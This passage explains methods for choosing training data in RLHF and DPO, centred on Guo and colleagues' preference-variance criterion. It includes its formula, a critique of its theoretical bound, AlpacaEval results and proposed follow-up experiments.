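New human labels for every round are expensive, so *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model on the policy's latest responses without them. The reward model scores the responses, drops the ambiguous ones, and trains on the rest as good or bad examples. This keeps the reward model up to date with what the policy writes, but it's hard to see how it could correct a mistake the reward model makes confidently, such as the preference for length.

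### Choosing prompts by preference variance

If the policy learns little from prompts whose responses get similar scores, a developer could avoid paying to label those prompts. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to DPO in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*. They use a reward model to choose the prompts, but train the policy directly on the preference pairs.

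For each prompt, the method samples several responses from the policy before training. An external reward model scores them, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts each pair of scores into a probability $p_{ij}$ that response $i$ beats response $j$. With $n$ responses, the preference variance is

$$\text{PVar}(x) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\Big(p_{ij}-\tfrac{1}{2}\Big)^2.$$

It is zero if all the responses have the same score and approaches 0.25 if all the scores are far apart. If two of five responses score far above the other three, and the scores within each group are equal, it is about 0.15.

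Guo and colleagues measured preference variance using five responses per prompt from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, also the model they trained in most experiments. The score therefore depends on the policy as well as the prompt. A prompt that one model always answers the same way could get widely varying answers from another model.

Their theoretical argument is weaker than it looks. They state that the DPO gradient for a prompt can't exceed a constant times the cube root of its preference variance, calculated from the policy's implicit margins. At the start of DPO all these margins are zero, so the variance and the bound are zero as well, but the first training step is not. A similar bound does hold at the first step if $p_{ij}$ is the labeller's probability of preferring $i$ and the labels are random draws from it. A pair of sampled responses then moves the model by

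$$\beta\,\big(p_{ij}-\tfrac{1}{2}\big)\,(g_i-g_j)$$

on average, where $g_i$ and $g_j$ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities. If the labeller's choices are coin tosses, the updates cancel.

In the main experiment, Guo and colleagues trained on either the half of the prompts with the highest preference variance, the half with the lowest, or a random half. For each prompt, they paired the response the reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

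| Policy and prompts | Highest half | Random half | Lowest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 36.2 | 34.9 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Chatbot Arena | 36.2 | 33.6 | 32.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 31.2 | 31.0 | 30.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Chatbot Arena | 32.5 | 29.1 | 28.2 |

The order is the same in every row, though the differences on UltraFeedback are small. Selecting data by preference variance also worked better than selecting by the largest score gap in all six comparisons on two other datasets, with margins of 0.4 to 2.1 points.

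Guo and colleagues also tested UltraFeedback's original, off-policy pairs. (They call the labels human, but GPT-4 produced them.) Training Llama on the 10% of prompts with the highest preference variance gave a length-controlled win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset. This suggests that a policy's own responses can help identify useful off-policy pairs. But the test did not include a random 10% for comparison, so the gain could come partly from training on less data.

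The main results also don't show whether the selected prompts are good for one policy in particular or good in general. "How to hack a computer?", one of the paper's examples of a high-variance prompt, would probably have high variance for many models. One could test this by training two copies of the same model, one on prompts selected with its own responses and the other on prompts selected with another model's responses, using the same preference pairs for any prompt in both selections.
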